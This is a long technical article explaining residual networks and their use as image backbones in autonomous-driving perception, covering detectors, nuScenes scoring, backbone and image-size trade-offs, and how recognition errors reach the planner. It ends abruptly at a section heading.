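# ResNet Image Recognition in Autonomous Driving: How It Is Used, How It Fails and How Its Errors Reach the Plan

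## Residual networks and the driving system around them

A residual network, or ResNet, is an image-recognition network in which each block adds its input to its output. Four researchers at Microsoft Research introduced the design in 2015 to classify photographs, and it spread quickly to other kinds of vision software. Many published driving systems use a ResNet as their backbone, the part that turns each camera image into a stack of numerical maps. Other parts of the system search those maps for vehicles, people, lanes and signs, and the car steers and brakes based partly on the results.

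### Convolutions, layers and feature maps

An image enters the network as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A convolution slides a small filter, often three pixels by three, across this grid. At each position, it multiplies the numbers under the filter by the filter's weights and adds the products to get one output number. The outputs form a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the image resembles the pattern in the weights, such as a vertical edge. A convolutional layer applies many filters and produces a stack of feature maps, each called a channel. The next layer applies its own filters to the whole stack.

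Between layers, the network applies a nonlinear function, usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which sets negative numbers to zero. Without this function, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single linear operation. A filter can also move two positions at a time (a stride of two), which halves the width and height of the resulting map.

The network learns its weights from labelled images, starting from random values. Training compares the network's output with the correct label, then works backwards from the last layer to the first to find the gradient, which is how much a small change in each weight would change the error. An optimiser then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and the process repeats over a very large number of images.

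### Why deeper networks got worse

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) showed that adding layers to a "plain" network, which simply stacks them, eventually stops improving its accuracy. The leading networks on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, had 16 to 30 layers by then, and adding more seemed the obvious way to improve them. He, Zhang and colleagues trained plain networks on 1.28 million ImageNet images. The 18-layer network's highest-ranked class was wrong for 27.94% of the validation images, a measure called top-1 error. The 34-layer network had a top-1 error of 28.54%.

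The 34-layer network also had the higher error on its own training images, so the problem was not the usual one of overfitting, in which a larger network memorises its training images and does worse on new ones. A better solution existed, because the 34-layer network could have copied the 18-layer network and used the extra layers to pass their input through unchanged. The optimiser did not find it, even when He and colleagues tripled the number of training steps. They found that the gradients in the plain networks were of healthy size, and left the cause of the difficulty open.

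### The residual block

Suppose that a few neighbouring layers ought to compute some function H(x) of their input x. In a plain network they have to learn H directly. He and colleagues had them learn only the difference between the desired output and the input, F(x) = H(x) − x, and then added the input back:

y = F(x) + x

A residual block adds its input x to the output of its layers, F(x), giving y = F(x) + x. In the two-layer version, F(x) = W₂σ(W₁x), where W₁ and W₂ are the layers' weights and σ is the ReLU. Another ReLU follows the addition. A shortcut connection with no weights of its own carries x around the layers. The addition requires x and F(x) to have the same shape. Where a block changes the number of channels or the size of the map, the shortcut can apply a matrix Wₛ to x to make the shapes match, giving y = F(x) + Wₛx.

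Residual and plain blocks can in principle represent the same functions, but the optimiser finds a good one more easily with residual blocks. If a residual block has nothing useful to add, the optimiser only has to push its weights towards zero for the input to pass through. In a plain network, several nonlinear layers would have to learn to copy the input exactly. Copying is rarely the best function for a block, but if the best function is a small correction to the input, the correction is easier to learn than the whole function.

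Evidence for this comes from an experiment in which Kaiming He and colleagues added shortcuts to the same 18-layer and 34-layer networks without adding any parameters. At 18 layers the error barely changed, from 27.94% to 27.88%, though training converged faster. At 34 layers it fell from 28.54% to 25.03%, which made the deeper network the more accurate of the two.

A year later He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, worked out what happens when blocks follow one another. Write x₁ for the input to the first of three blocks and x₄ for the output of the third. Substituting each block's equation into the next gives

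x₄ = x₁ + F₁(x₁) + F₂(x₂) + F₃(x₃)

and, with E for the error that training tries to reduce, the chain rule gives

∂E/∂x₁ = ∂E/∂x₄ × (1 + ∂(F₁ + F₂ + F₃)/∂x₁)

The 1 in the brackets carries the gradient from the third block directly back to the first, however small the weights in between. In a plain network, the gradient is a product with one factor per layer, and a long product can shrink towards zero or grow very large. The equations are exact only if the shortcut passes x on unchanged and nothing follows the addition. The original block applies a ReLU after the addition, so the equations are an approximation for ordinary ResNets.

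The algebra does not prove that blocked gradients limited the plain networks, and the healthy gradients measured in 2015 count somewhat against that explanation. Better evidence comes from experiments in which He and colleagues altered the shortcut in a 110-layer ResNet. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images in ten classes, and took the median of five runs. The test error was 6.61% with the shortcut unchanged. It rose to 12.35% when they halved the signal on both the shortcut and the layers, and to 12.22% when they put a small convolution on the shortcut. That convolution could have learned to copy its input, which would have restored the original network, yet the training error also rose. The change therefore made the network harder to optimise, and a clear path through the network seems to matter.

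Adding layers to a ResNet does not always make it more accurate. In the 2015 paper, a 1,202-layer ResNet trained without difficulty on CIFAR-10, but its test error was 7.93%, worse than that of a 110-layer ResNet with a similar training error. Kaiming He and colleagues attributed this to overfitting on a small dataset.

### Stages and sizes

ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 use blocks of two 3×3 convolutions. ResNet-50 and deeper versions use a three-layer "bottleneck" block, which saves computation. In the first stage of ResNet-50, a 1×1 convolution, which mixes the channels at a single position, reduces 256 channels to 64. A 3×3 convolution then works on those 64, and another 1×1 convolution restores the 256. The three layers have 69,632 weights in total, slightly fewer than the 73,728 in a pair of 3×3 convolutions on 64 channels. A pair of 3×3 convolutions on all 256 channels would need about 1.2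 million.

All standard ResNets begin with a convolution and a pooling step, which keeps the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Together these shrink the image by a factor of four in each direction. Four stages of blocks follow, producing feature maps that are 4, 8, 16 and 32 times smaller than the image in each direction. For the 224×224 crops in the ImageNet experiments, the maps are 56, 28, 14 and 7 cells wide. For a camera image of 1,280×704 pixels, the first stage produces a map of 320×176 cells and the last a map of 40×22. A distant pedestrian 30 pixels tall spans seven or eight cells in the first map and less than one in the last. The later maps have more channels and draw on a wider area of the image, so they carry more information about what an object is but less about exactly where it is.

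The figures below come from *Models and pre-trained weights*, the catalogue of trained networks for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. A multiplication and its addition together count as one operation here, and the accuracies are for the library's original weights.

| Network | Blocks in the four stages | Parameters (millions) | Operations per 224×224 crop (billions) | ImageNet top-1 accuracy |
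|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 11.7 | 1.81 | 69.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 3, 4, 6, 3 | 21.8 | 3.66 | 73.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 3, 4, 6, 3 (bottleneck) | 25.6 | 4.09 | 76.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 3, 4, 23, 3 (bottleneck) | 44.5 | 7.80 | 77.4% |

Two networks called ResNet-50 can differ in design and training. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* gives 3.8 billion operations for ResNet-50, slightly fewer than PyTorch's version needs, probably because PyTorch's version halves the feature map at a different layer inside the block, as its *ResNet* page explains. Training matters more than this design change. Newer weights for the same ResNet-50 raise its accuracy by 4.7 percentage points to 80.9%, while moving from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101 with the older weights adds only 1.2 points. The number of operations also grows with the size of the image. The 1,280×704 camera frame has about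 18 times as many pixels as the 224×224 crop, so ResNet-50 needs roughly 73 billion operations per frame.

The best-known ResNet result is a top-5 error of 3.57% on the ImageNet test set, which won the benchmark's 2015 classification contest. Top-5 error counts an image as wrong only if the correct class is not among the network's five highest-ranked guesses. Kaiming He and colleagues got this figure by combining the outputs of six networks of different depths. Their best single network, with 152 layers, had a top-5 error of 4.49% on the validation images, and ResNet-50 had 5.25%.

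An ImageNet classifier gives each photograph one label, but a driving system must also locate what is in the scene. Engineers therefore replace the final classification layer with a detection head, which turns the backbone's features into boxes and classes (or into lanes or segmented areas). He and colleagues tried this on COCO, a benchmark of everyday scenes with many objects, by replacing the older VGG-16 backbone in an existing detector, Faster R-CNN, with ResNet-101. Mean average precision, a score based on finding the right objects and fitting boxes tightly around them, rose from 21.2% to 27.2%. The rest of the detector stayed the same, so the improvement came from the backbone.

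### From detections to steering and braking

In a modular driving stack, separate parts handle recognition, tracking, prediction, planning and control, and each passes a defined output to the next. Autoware, an open-source driving software project, documents such a stack in detail. Suppose a car running Autoware, called the ego vehicle, comes up behind a cyclist.

Recognition receives camera images, distance measurements from lidar (a laser scanner) and radar data. It outputs a list of the objects present at that moment, with a class and usually a position, size and heading for each. The detectors described in Autoware's *Perception component design* can output twelve classes, including bicycle, pedestrian, animal and "unknown". Some camera detectors draw boxes only in the flat image, while others combine images from several cameras to place objects in three dimensions. In systems that use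 a ResNet, it is part of a detector like these.

The tracker receives these lists, from up to twelve detectors at once in Autoware. It links detections of the same object across frames and gives the object an identity and a velocity, so a series of separate boxes becomes a single cyclist moving at 5 metres per second. Developers can specify which properties to trust from each detector and whether that detector may start a new track. Another module uses the tracks to retain an object when a detector briefly misses it.

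The prediction stage combines the tracked objects with a map of the lanes and passes on several possible paths for each object, each with a probability. For example, a cyclist might continue straight or turn left at the junction.

Planning receives the objects and their predicted paths, the states of the traffic lights, the map, the route and the ego vehicle's motion. It outputs a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at every point. According to Autoware's *Planning component design*, a trajectory usually covers ten seconds in steps of a tenth of a second. For example, a trajectory might have the car slow down, wait for a gap and pass a cyclist.

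The control component turns the trajectory into commands. In Autoware's *Control component design*, these are targets for the steering angle and its rate of change, and for speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). An adapter converts them into pedal positions or whatever other inputs the vehicle needs. Before commands reach the vehicle, a gate limits abnormal values such as a sudden jump in steering.

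Autoware also picks out the lidar points that belong to anything the car must avoid, including walls, trees and kerbs, and the planner can use these points for an emergency stop without relying on the object list. The car may therefore still stop for a cyclist whom every camera detector misses. A vehicle with only cameras lacks this lidar backup. The details vary between stacks, but splitting the work into modules is common. Version 3.0 of Apollo, another open driving platform, also had separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control.

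An end-to-end planner replaces most of this chain with a network trained to turn sensor data into a planned path. Some versions keep intermediate outputs such as bounding boxes, and others have none. Autoware's developers have packaged one such planner, VAD, which maps six camera images to a trajectory. It was trained on simulated driving, and the default system does not launch it. Autoware's *Architecture 2.0* keeps the modular stack with hand-written planning rules as the default and offers a learned planner as an option.

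The argument for end-to-end training is that fixed interfaces waste computation and lose information. A separate recognition part may process objects that do not affect the plan, and a planner that receives only boxes cannot use anything the boxes leave out. However, Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture* warns that a single network without explicit intermediate outputs is hard to debug and validate, since there is no list of objects to check when the path is wrong. Both arguments are engineers' reasoning about design, not backed by measurements. An end-to-end planner also needs a backbone, so either design may contain a ResNet.

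### Kinds of recognition error

When a stack does produce a list of objects, its errors fall into four kinds.

- **False positive:** the detector reports an object that is not there. Steam rises from a manhole, and the list contains a car in the ego vehicle's lane.
- **False negative:** the detector fails to report an object that is there. A child steps out between two parked vans, and the list contains only the vans.
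- **Misclassification:** the detector finds the object and gives it the wrong class. It labels a cyclist as a pedestrian, and the predicted paths may then be too slow.
- **Position error:** the detector finds the object and puts it in the wrong place. A stationary lorry is 40 metres ahead, and its box is at 46 metres.

The borders between these depend partly on choices by the people running the test. A detector gives each box a confidence score, and the system discards boxes that score below a threshold the developers choose. Raising the threshold removes some false positives but produces more false negatives. Evaluators also decide how far a box may lie from the real object and still count as a match. If the lorry's box falls outside that limit, the one mistake counts twice, as a false positive at 46 metres and a false negative at 40.

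Distribution shift and adversarial examples can each produce any of these errors. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a network learned from and the data it receives in use, as when a detector trained on dry Californian streets has to work in a Norwegian snowstorm. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a network get it wrong, such as a stop sign with stickers patterned to make a detector miss it.

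## Choosing the network, the image size and the detector

A planner needs object positions in metres, but a ResNet produces feature maps, which are grids of numbers tied to positions in a flat image. The detector has to convert these maps into positions in metres. It is worth choosing first because it determines which feature maps the ResNet must supply and how much computing time the ResNet can take.

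### Boxes and areas in the flat image

A feature map's stride is the number of image pixels between neighbouring cells. The four stages of a ResNet produce maps with strides of 4, 8, 16 and 32. Most detectors add a feature pyramid to combine the fine detail of the early maps with the richer content of the late ones. The pyramid doubles the width and height of the stride-32 map, passes the stride-16 map through a 1×1 convolution so that both have the same number of channels, and adds the two. It then repeats the step with the stride-8 map and sometimes the stride-4 map. The detector can look for a nearby lorry on a coarse map and a distant cyclist on a fine one.

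A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first runs a small network over the ResNet's feature maps to propose rectangles that might contain an object of any kind. For each rectangle, it cuts out the matching features, resamples them to a fixed size and predicts a class and a correction to the rectangle's edges. A one-stage detector skips the proposals and, at every cell of every map, predicts a class (or "background") and the distances to the four sides of a box. This is usually faster, and the running time depends less on how crowded the street is.

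Both designs tend to produce several boxes for one object, since neighbouring cells respond to it. Non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates by keeping the box with the highest confidence and deleting any box that overlaps it too much. The boxes around two pedestrians walking close together may overlap enough for this step to delete one.

A segmentation head assigns a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes. It enlarges and combines the feature maps, and a final convolution scores each class at each position. Per-pixel labels suit things that a box fits poorly, such as the road surface or a lane marking.

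None of these outputs includes a distance. A later module can estimate the distance from the height of the box by assuming the object's real height, or from the point where the box meets the road by assuming the road is flat. It can also use the lidar points that fall inside the box. Other detectors predict the position directly.

### Objects in metres from one camera

FCOS3D keeps the layout of a one-stage image detector and adds the outputs needed to describe a 3D box. As *Towards 3D Object Detection with 2D Supervision* (2022) explains, its backbone feeds a pyramid of five feature maps, and two branches of layers process each map. One branch predicts the class at each cell. The other predicts the offset from the cell to the point in the image where the 3D object's centre would appear, the depth of that centre, and the object's width, length, height and heading.

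Geometry then turns the image point and the depth into a position. Let f be the camera's focal length in pixels. A point u pixels to the right of the image centre, at depth d, is this far to the right of the camera:

x = u × d / f

The same formula with vertical pixels gives the height. Suppose the centre of a parked van appears 200 pixels right of the image centre, the focal length is 1,266 pixels and the network predicts a depth of 40 metres. The formula then places the van 6.3 metres to the right. If the network predicts 46 metres instead, the calculated position is 7.3 metres to the right and 6 metres further away. A final step for each image uses the camera's mounting position and angle to convert the result to the car's coordinates. FCOS3D treats each camera image separately, so another step has to merge the lists of detected objects from all the cameras.

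This method is weakest at estimating depth. A small object nearby and a large one further away can look the same in one image, so the network has to rely on learned cues such as the usual size of a car. *MonoDTR* (2022), which builds on FCOS3D, attributes its example of a bad box to wrong depth and calls this typical of single-camera detection. PGD, a successor to FCOS3D, combines the direct depth estimate with a probabilistic estimate and a geometric one, according to *Monocular 2D Camera-based Proximity Monitoring for Human-Machine Collision Warning on Construction Sites* (2023).

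### Overhead maps from estimated depth

A bird's-eye-view detector combines image features from all the cameras in a top-down grid of the surroundings, then runs the detection head on the grid, so a bus that spans two cameras can appear as one object. Lift-Splat, a method from 2020, fills the grid by estimating depth. *BEVDet* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) builds a 3D detector around this method. A typical version uses images of 704×256 pixels.

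1. The backbone and a small pyramid turn each of the six camera images into a map at stride 16, which is 44 cells wide and 16 high.
2. For each cell, the network scores a series of depths from 1 to 60 metres, one metre apart. The scores add up to 1.
3. The network places a copy of the cell's features at every depth along the line of sight and multiplies each copy by the score for that depth. Six cameras produce about 250,000 such points.
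4. Camera geometry gives each point a position around the car. The network adds together all points above the same square of ground. The squares are 0.8 metres wide and the grid extends 51.2 metres from the car in each direction, which makes 128×128 squares.
5. A second network processes this grid. It also consists of residual blocks, so BEVDet contains a ResNet even when its image backbone is something else.
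6. The head scores each square for the presence of an object's centre. It also predicts the exact position, size, heading and velocity.

A peak in the fiftieth square ahead of the car means an object is about 40 metres away. If the depth scores for a cyclist are 0.6 at 22 metres and 0.3 at 23 metres, most of the cyclist's features end up close together. If the scores are spread between 15 and 30 metres, the features spread out along the line of sight, and the second network has to locate the cyclist among them.

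### Overhead maps from attention

Other detectors use attention, a kind of weighted average whose weights the network computes from the data. *DETR3D* (2021) starts with a fixed set of queries, each a list of numbers that stands for a possible object. The network computes a 3D point from each query, uses the camera geometry to find where that point would appear in the images, and reads the backbone's features there. It updates the query with these features and repeats the process several times. The final output for each query is either a class and a box in metres, or "no object".

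BEVFormer gives every square of an overhead grid its own query. *M&M3D* (2023) describes this as local attention in a BEV grid. For each square, BEVFormer projects points at several heights into the camera images and averages the features around them with learned weights. It also reuses the grid from the previous moment, which helps it estimate speed and retain objects that are briefly hidden. A detection head then detects objects from the grid.

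Neither detector needs an explicit depth estimate for each image cell, but the same depth ambiguity remains because every point along a line of sight appears at the same place in the image. Queries at 20 and 30 metres along one line of sight may sample identical features, and the network has to learn which distance fits them.

### How nuScenes scores a detector

Most comparisons of these detectors use nuScenes, a dataset that Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues recorded in Boston and Singapore (*nuScenes*, 2019). It has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, labelled twice a second. According to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026), the 150 validation scenes contain 6,019 labelled moments and roughly 122,000 objects within scoring range.

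The main accuracy measure is mean average precision (mAP). Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects it finds. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The nuScenes version leaves out the parts of the curve where precision or recall is below 10%.

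In a flat image, a predicted box usually counts as correct if it overlaps the real one enough. Caesar and colleagues instead match boxes of the same class by the distance between their centres on the ground, because a pedestrian's box is so narrow that a small position error can leave no overlap at all. They calculate average precision for ten classes with limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres, then average the 40 results. If a lorry is 40 metres away and its predicted box is at 46 metres, the box fails every limit. A box 3 metres off counts as correct only under the 4-metre limit.

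The nuScenes detection score, NDS, combines mAP with five errors:

NDS = 1/10 × [5 × mAP + Σ(1 − min(1, error))]

The sum covers errors in position (metres), size (one minus the overlap after aligning the boxes), heading (radians), velocity (metres per second) and attributes (the share of labels, such as sitting or standing, that are wrong). Caesar and colleagues calculate these errors only for boxes within 2 metres of a matching object. For BEVDet with a ResNet-50, mAP is 0.298 and the errors, in the same order, are 0.725, 0.279, 0.589, 0.860 and 0.245. Five times mAP is 1.490, and subtracting each error from one and adding the results gives 2.302. NDS is a tenth of the total, or 0.379.

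Both mAP and NDS can hide differences that matter on the road. Caesar and colleagues compared PointPillars, a lidar detector, with MonoDIS, a camera detector, and found almost equal mAP (0.305 and 0.304). The lidar detector scored much higher on pedestrians (0.597 against 0.370) but much lower on bicycles (0.011 against 0.245), which return few lidar points. NDS gives no credit for velocity once the error reaches 1 metre per second, so it treats an error of 1 metre per second the same as an error of 5. Several camera detectors are already past that limit.

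### Comparing the detectors

Huang and colleagues collected the following validation results. The speeds are for a set of six images on a desktop graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX 3090.

| Detector | Image size | mAP | NDS | Position error (m) | Velocity error (m/s) | Sets per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 1,600×900 | 0.295 | 0.372 | 0.806 | 1.315 | 1.7 |
| PGD | 1,600×900 | 0.335 | 0.409 | 0.732 | 1.285 | 1.4 |
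| DETR3D | 1,600×900 | 0.303 | 0.374 | 0.860 | 0.967 | 2.0 |
| BEVDet-Tiny | 704×256 | 0.312 | 0.392 | 0.691 | 0.909 | 15.6 |
| BEVDet-Base | 1,600×640 | 0.393 | 0.472 | 0.608 | 0.822 | 1.9 |

BEVDet-Tiny slightly outscored FCOS3D with an eighth of the pixels. Its newer backbone, a Swin transformer, does not explain the result, since BEVDet with a ResNet-50 scored 0.298 mAP and 0.379 NDS, also slightly higher than FCOS3D. BEVDet's speed advantage is less certain because Huang and colleagues timed the single-camera detectors on one image and divided the speed by six. They acknowledge that processing the images together could be faster.

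FCOS3D had a lower attribute error than BEVDet-Tiny, at 0.170 against 0.247. Huang and colleagues suspect that attributes depend on appearance, which is easier to judge in the original image. The difference could matter if the prediction stage treats a standing pedestrian differently from a walking one.

None of the velocity errors is small compared with a pedestrian's walking speed of about 1.4 metres per second. Images from a single moment contain little direct evidence of motion. When Caesar and colleagues gave their lidar detector ten successive scans instead of one, its velocity error fell from 1.21 to 0.30 metres per second. A camera detector that uses only the current images leaves most of the velocity estimation to the tracker.

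### Comparing backbones

Few published comparisons change only the backbone, because papers often introduce a new detector, image size and training method together. Huang and colleagues came close to isolating the backbone's effect by testing three backbones inside BEVDet.

| Image backbone | Image size | mAP | NDS | Operations (billions) | Sets per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 704×256 | 0.298 | 0.379 | 183.8 | 16.7 |
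| ResNet-101 | 704×256 | 0.302 | 0.381 | 223.6 | 14.3 |
| Swin-T | 704×256 | 0.312 | 0.392 | 215.3 | 15.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 1,056×384 | 0.318 | 0.389 | 311.8 | 11.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 1,056×384 | 0.330 | 0.396 | 452.0 | 9.3 |
| Swin-T | 1,056×384 | 0.333 | 0.410 | 370.5 | 8.9 |

Swin-T is the smallest common version of the Swin transformer. It divides the image into small patches, applies attention within local windows, and shifts the windows between layers so that information can spread across them. Its feature maps have the same four strides as a ResNet's, so it is easy to substitute for one.

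With the smaller images, ResNet-101 improved on ResNet-50 by only 0.004. The comparison puts ResNet-101 at a slight disadvantage, because Huang and colleagues kept the total number of parameters similar across the three versions, so the ResNet-101 version had a smaller network for processing the overhead grid. The table also gives only one result per version, and a gain this small could easily come from the random starting weights. *CAM3DNet* (2026), which introduces a newer multi-camera detector, checks for this by training its ResNet-50 version three times with different random seeds.

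*The Impact of Different Backbone Architecture on Autonomous Vehicle Dataset* (2023) reported a similar result for 2D boxes. On nuScenes images, mAP was 0.400 with ResNet-50, 0.402 with ResNet-101 and 0.459 with Swin-T. For small objects, the scores were 0.197, 0.191 and 0.251, so the additional ResNet layers did not help. Swin-T was slower, at 2.2 images per second against 3.4 for ResNet-50. Res2Net-101, a ResNet variant that processes features at several scales inside each block, was the most accurate of the convolutional networks.

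The other common candidates differ from a standard ResNet in these ways:

- **ResNet-18 and ResNet-34** have fewer layers and give up some accuracy to save time.
- **RegNet** keeps the residual block and uses a simple rule to set the width and number of blocks in each stage.
- **VoVNet** is a convolutional network that joins the outputs of several layers once, at the end of a block. Its designers were aiming for speed and low energy use on graphics processors, and they compared it mainly with DenseNet and ResNet in *An Energy and GPU-Computation Efficient Backbone Network for Real-Time Object Detection* (2019).
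- **Vision transformers** (ViTs) usually apply attention across the whole image. With 16-pixel patches, a 704×256 image has 704 patches and about half a million pairs of patches to compare. A 1,600×900 image has eight times as many pixels but about 31 million pairs.

VoVNet is especially hard to judge from published scores. *DepthFusion* (2025) compares detectors that use both lidar and cameras. Three of them, FUTR3D, CMT and SparseLIF, use VoVNet with images 1,600 pixels wide, so readers cannot separate the effect of the backbone from that of the larger image.

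Operation counts are a poor guide to speed. At 1,056×384, Swin-T needed fewer operations than ResNet-101 and still ran slightly slower. DETR3D needed half as many operations as FCOS3D but was barely faster. Software can matter more than the choice of network. Huang and colleagues cut BEVDet-Tiny's time per set from 137 to 64 milliseconds by rewriting the step that adds features into the overhead grid. Replacing ResNet-101 with ResNet-50 at the same image size saves only about 10 milliseconds. An engineer therefore has to time the complete detector on the computer that will go into the car.

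Memory use depends on the image size as well as the network. At two bytes per number, the weights of ResNet-50 take up 51 megabytes and those of ResNet-101 take up 89. For six images, the output of the first stage takes up 35 megabytes at 704×256 and 276 megabytes at 1,600×900. When a computer is only running the network, it can discard most layer outputs soon after using them, but training normally has to keep many of them to calculate the gradients.

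Training choices can also matter more than the backbone. Without data augmentation, which varies the training examples by flipping, rotating and rescaling them, BEVDet-Tiny reached 0.230 mAP early and then overfitted, finishing at 0.174. With augmentation of both the images and the overhead grid, it finished at 0.312. A change to non-maximum suppression, the step that removes duplicate boxes, added 0.017, slightly more than replacing ResNet-50 with Swin-T. Pedestrians often occupy less ground than one 0.8-metre square, so duplicate boxes for the same person may not overlap, and the ordinary method fails to remove them. Huang and colleagues temporarily enlarged the boxes before checking for overlap, which raised average precision from 0.297 to 0.345 for pedestrians and from 0.425 to 0.500 for traffic cones.

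### What pre-training adds

A driving dataset is small compared with the range of things a camera records, so engineers usually start from a backbone already trained on another task. The choice of task can greatly affect accuracy. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, DETR3D's mAP rose from 0.303 to 0.349 and its NDS from 0.374 to 0.434, with no change in model size, when it started from a backbone trained for 3D detection as part of FCOS3D. The gain is several times larger than any difference between backbones at the same image size in BEVDet.

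Many comparisons mix the effect of a network's design with the effect of its pre-training. *Focal-PETR* (2022), a multi-camera detector, starts its ResNet-50 with weights from ImageNet, its ResNet-101 with weights from FCOS3D, and its VoVNet-99 with weights from DD3D, a 3D detector whose pre-training relied on lidar. If the VoVNet version scores highest, the network's design may be only part of the reason.

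Comparisons of newer backbones have the same problem. *Object Concepts Emerge from Motion* (2026) tests a new pre-training method on Swin transformers inside BEVFormer v2. It compares them with vision transformers pre-trained by DINOv2 and DINOv3, two methods that learn from unlabelled images. At 704×256, the small Swin clearly outscored both small vision transformers, but the gap narrowed or reversed for larger networks. The architecture and the pre-training changed together, so the experiment does not establish which caused the differences in score.

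Pre-training does not always help this much. Caesar and colleagues trained PointPillars, a lidar detector, and it reached an NDS of 0.442 from random weights and 0.449 with a backbone pre-trained on ImageNet. ImageNet's photographs are a less obvious preparation for lidar data than for camera images.

### Image size and the distant pedestrian

A pedestrian 1.7 metres tall stands 60 metres ahead of the car. An object's height in the image is the focal length times its real height, divided by its distance. With a focal length of about 1,266 pixels for the nuScenes front camera, the pedestrian is

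1,266 × 1.7 / 60 = 36 pixels tall.

*CoIn3D* (2026), which studies how detectors handle different camera layouts, lists a rounded focal length of 1,250 pixels, which gives a height of 35 pixels. The nominal 70-degree field of view in the nuScenes paper would imply a focal length of about 1,140 pixels and a height of 32 pixels, so the measured focal length is safer to use than the nominal field of view.

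Resizing the image from 1,600 to 704 pixels wide shrinks the pedestrian to 16 pixels tall. That is four cells at stride 4, two at stride 8, one at stride 16 and half a cell at stride 32. A pedestrian half a cell tall may still be detectable, because each cell draws on a wide area of the image. But the few hundred numbers in each cell also have to describe the surrounding road, parked cars and buildings, so a small pedestrian may have little effect on them.

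Shrinking the image also makes distance estimates less accurate. If a system estimates distance from height, a one-pixel error changes the estimate by about 4 metres for the 16-pixel figure, compared with less than 2 metres in the full-size image.

BEVDet loses slightly less resolution. It resizes the image to 48% of its original width, then crops the sides and the top, which leaves the pedestrian 17 pixels tall in a 704×256 image. BEVDet still could not report this pedestrian, who is outside its 51.2-metre grid. No choice of backbone or image size would change that, so the detector's range needs checking before its accuracy.

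Within the grid, larger images help. With squares of 0.4 metres, Huang and colleagues raised BEVDet's mAP from 0.315 to 0.360 and its NDS from 0.410 to 0.438 by increasing the image from 704×256 to 1,408×512, but the speed halved from 10 to 5 sets per second. The backbone table includes options that add less time. Replacing ResNet-50 with ResNet-101 at 704×256 adds 10 milliseconds and 0.004 mAP. Keeping ResNet-50 and enlarging the image to 1,056×384 adds 28 milliseconds and 0.020 mAP, which is more mAP per millisecond. Switching to Swin-T at the smaller size gains even more per millisecond, adding 0.014 mAP for about 4 milliseconds, though the ranking could change on a car's own processor.

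Another approach keeps the large image but processes only its more active regions. *SparseViT* (2023) does this with a Swin backbone in BEVDet. It matched the accuracy of the ordinary Swin-T with 1.8 times fewer operations and ran 1.5 times as fast. At half the original running time, its mAP was 0.300, compared with 0.287 for shrinking the image to 528×192.

A slower detector also uses up road. Weng and Yun, in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, give the stopping distance as

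v² / 2a + v × L

where v is the speed, a the maximum braking and L the delay between sensing and acting. A car at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres. The 64 milliseconds that BEVDet-Tiny takes add 1.3 metres, and the roughly 530 milliseconds that BEVDet-Base takes add more than 10. Tracking, planning and the brakes themselves add further delay.

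Weng and Yun tested this trade-off in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a ResNet-34 that controls the car from one camera. Reducing the image to three quarters of its width and height caused many more red-light violations but hardly affected lane keeping, presumably because traffic lights are smaller than lane markings. Delay had a sharper effect. The car completed at least 91% of its routes with up to 100 milliseconds of added delay, but fewer than 9% with 200 milliseconds.

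The car then switched between image sizes, using small images on open road and full-size ones within 5 metres of a traffic light. Under the looser of two time limits, it committed 15 red-light violations, compared with 42 when it always used small images. The switching relied on perfect knowledge of where the lights were, which a real car would need to get from a map. Each configuration had only 12 runs, so the direction of these results is more reliable than their size.

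Changing the camera can undo all of this tuning. *CoIn3D* lists a focal length of 2,050 pixels for the cameras in Waymo's public dataset, which would make the pedestrian at 60 metres 58 pixels tall. In the nuScenes camera, a person 58 pixels tall is only about 37 metres away. To isolate the effect, *CoIn3D* re-rendered nuScenes scenes as Waymo's cameras would have captured them. A detector trained on this camera layout scored 0.436 mAP, and one trained on the original layout scored 0.126. Correcting for camera geometry raised the second score to 0.401. A manufacturer that changes the lens or moves the camera therefore has to test the detector again, and probably retrain it.

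### Where ResNets remain in use

In published research, ResNets no longer lead in accuracy but are still a standard point of comparison. *CAM3DNet*, from April 2026, reports versions with ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and VoVNet-99. *DepthFusion* compares detectors in groups that share a backbone, with one group for ResNet-50 and another for Swin-T. ResNet-50 is still worth testing partly because so many earlier results use it. Researchers also reuse older detectors. *Bandwidth-adaptive Cloud-Assisted 360-Degree 3D Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), for example, uses a pre-trained BEVFormer without further training.

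Much of the work with larger networks now uses transformers. *Object Concepts Emerge from Motion*, from September 2026, compares only Swin and vision transformers. With 1,600×900 images, its NDS rises steadily from the smallest Swin to the largest. This gain is more useful to a researcher with a powerful computer than to an engineer who has to process images from six cameras many times a second.

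Research papers are weak evidence of what runs in commercial cars. Tesla's engineers described a RegNet backbone at the company's AI Day in August 2021, so a residual network was then part of a system on public roads. Five years later, that presentation is also weak evidence of what Tesla runs now, since a company can replace the backbone in an update without drivers noticing. Anyone assessing a particular vehicle needs the exact network, weights, image size and camera calibration in the software version under test.

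## Following a recognition error to the brakes

A recognition error can change how a car drives only by changing one of the planner's inputs. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks on driving systems, lists the main ones: whether an obstacle exists, its position and class, its predicted path, the lanes, the traffic lights and signs, the car's own position, and the route. If a detector labels a van as a lorry and the planner treats the two alike, the mistake has no effect. By checking how the planner uses its inputs, an engineer can rule out many errors before testing any detector, and then work out which of the others could change the plan.

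### Probing the planner

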